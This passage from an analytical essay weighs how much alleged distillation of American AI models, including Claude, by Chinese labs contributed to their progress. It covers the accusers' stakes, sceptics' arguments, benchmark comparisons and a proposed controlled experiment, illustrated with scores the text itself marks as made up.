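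Both results fit the published experiments in which students learned less from reworded traces. They show that the exact reasoning is worth protecting. But a student that gained 8.6 points from training on full traces rather than summaries could still have gotten most of its 80.4% score from its own pretraining, so the difference is little help in estimating how much the teacher contributed in total.

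Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says distillation can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training text contains little about those subjects. The second finding would be strong evidence of broad transfer, because the student would have improved outside the area its data covered. The report gives no scores for either finding, so readers can't tell how large the effects were or whether further training of any kind would have produced them.

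### Interests and replies

The accusers have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and it supports US limits on chip exports to China. In its February statement, it argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models and therefore isn't evidence that the chip limits are failing. The US agencies represent a government that treats AI as a contest with China. But 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

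China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI. DeepSeek said web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not intentionally added such synthetic text in the last phase of pretraining. That response doesn't cover the later allegations about Claude. SCSP also reports a denial by Alibaba, but it concerns a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

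Some of the sceptics have interests too. Lambert builds open models with synthetic data. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, an essay that plays down the Chinese companies' dependence on American models, comes from a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs.

### How much the text may have helped

In February, Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter for its next model, but thought the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns were large enough to improve post-training meaningfully. Olmo 3, by comparison, used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert considered ten times as much reasonable. Even so, Lambert didn't think distillation was crucial to the Chinese models' abilities, partly because training on text from a given teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse. The judgment about DeepSeek predates the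 12.1 million exchanges of July and may no longer hold.

According to Lambert's later post, developers use the teacher's text mainly in supervised fine-tuning or just before it, to give a model its first examples of a kind of reasoning. This probably helps most when a model enters a field where US developers are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Developers then do a lot of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. As they have expanded reinforcement learning, copied text has contributed a smaller share of the final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, which agrees with some of the experiments on small students.

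*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) describes the teacher's text as a "cold start" for reinforcement learning, because a few good examples help a model earn its first rewards. The essay argues that this help is convenient but replaceable. DeepSeek trained the first version of R1 from a base model without such examples, and a developer can also sample many answers from its own model and train on the best. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write solutions, as US companies do. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt the independent companies most.

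The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view, arguing that distillation helps give China a reliable way to remain "an even faster follower".

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because distillation can save a great deal of time without being necessary. DeepSeek found that distilling R1 into a 32B Qwen model worked better than training the same model with a long run of reinforcement learning. A company with a much larger model and better reinforcement learning might need distillation less, but nobody outside these companies knows how much less.

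### What the benchmarks can and can't show

If Chinese models had mostly copied the look of familiar solutions, they should do well on established tests and badly on new ones. The table shows scores from *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published by Cognition, a US company that sells coding agents. At first, the scores seem to fit this pattern.

| Coding test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
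|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 67.4% | 72.7% | 67.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 91.4% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.9% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 55.8% | 37.3% | 20.3% |

Kimi K3 is within 7 points of Fable 5.1 on three of the tests and 34 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4, a later and much harder version of Terminal-Bench. But Grok 4.6, an American model that neither Anthropic nor the agencies accuse of imitation, has almost the same pattern of scores. Most other models score well below Fable on Terminal-Bench 4, however their developers trained them, so K3's low score there isn't a sign of distillation.

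Reinforcement learning can also raise scores by about as much as the gaps in question. In July, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) described how Cognition had further trained Kimi K2.7, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The score on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, rose from 30.1% to 42.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.5%, so the extra training closed about three-quarters of the gap. With Kimi K3, further reinforcement learning added 4.5 to 5.8 points on each test in the table. Someone who knew only the final scores could easily have credited a gain of this size to a teacher model.

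The timing of Chinese progress doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. On an index of more than 50 benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI, charted by SCSP, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, about 3 behind when R1 came out in January 2025, and about 9 behind by November 2025. So most of the narrowing came before, or just as, the campaigns in the federal advisory began, and the gap grew while they continued. But developers may have collected text earlier unnoticed, and the agencies say that R1 itself benefited from distillation. SCSP concludes that benchmark data can't separate Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation.

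Chinese developers also distil their own models. DeepSeek-V4, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash learned from specialist or earlier versions of themselves, and the small Qwen3 models learned from a larger Qwen, as Hugging Face explains. Evidence that a Chinese model learned from a teacher therefore does not show that the teacher was American. The companies also differ in pretraining data, model size and computing power, any of which could produce a better model.

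### The missing controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of a commercial teacher's answers, a developer would fine-tune several copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts. Some copies would get the commercial teacher's answers, and others would get answers from an open model or the developer's own earlier model. If the developer compared the first group only with untrained copies, it would attribute to the commercial teacher gains that any good set of worked solutions might bring. The developer would then put all the copies through identical reinforcement learning and test them before and after it, on problems written after the data was collected.

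The test after reinforcement learning matters most, as these made-up scores illustrate:

| | Commercial teacher's answers | Open model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 55% | 40% |
| After the same reinforcement learning | 72% | 70% |

A developer who compared the models only after fine-tuning would measure a 15-point benefit from the commercial teacher, but only 2 points of it would remain in the finished model. If the second pair of scores were 72% and 57% instead, the full benefit would have lasted. Recording how much more reinforcement learning the second group needs to catch up would test the agencies' claim that distillation shortens development. Measuring pass@k would also help separate new ability from elicitation.

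The experiment would also have to vary scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of US AI companies, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and the computing power available for training. A result from a 7-billion-parameter student and a million exchanges might not hold for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The accused companies could run the comparison at full size, but publishing it would mean admitting what they had collected. Anthropic or OpenAI could run a smaller version by training an open Chinese base model on their own models' text.

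*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions. Anthropic's October safeguards may provide a rough answer sooner than an experiment would. If the supply of Claude's reasoning really has fallen by 90% or more, companies that depended on it should now improve more slowly, unless they switch to other teacher models or have already stored enough text.
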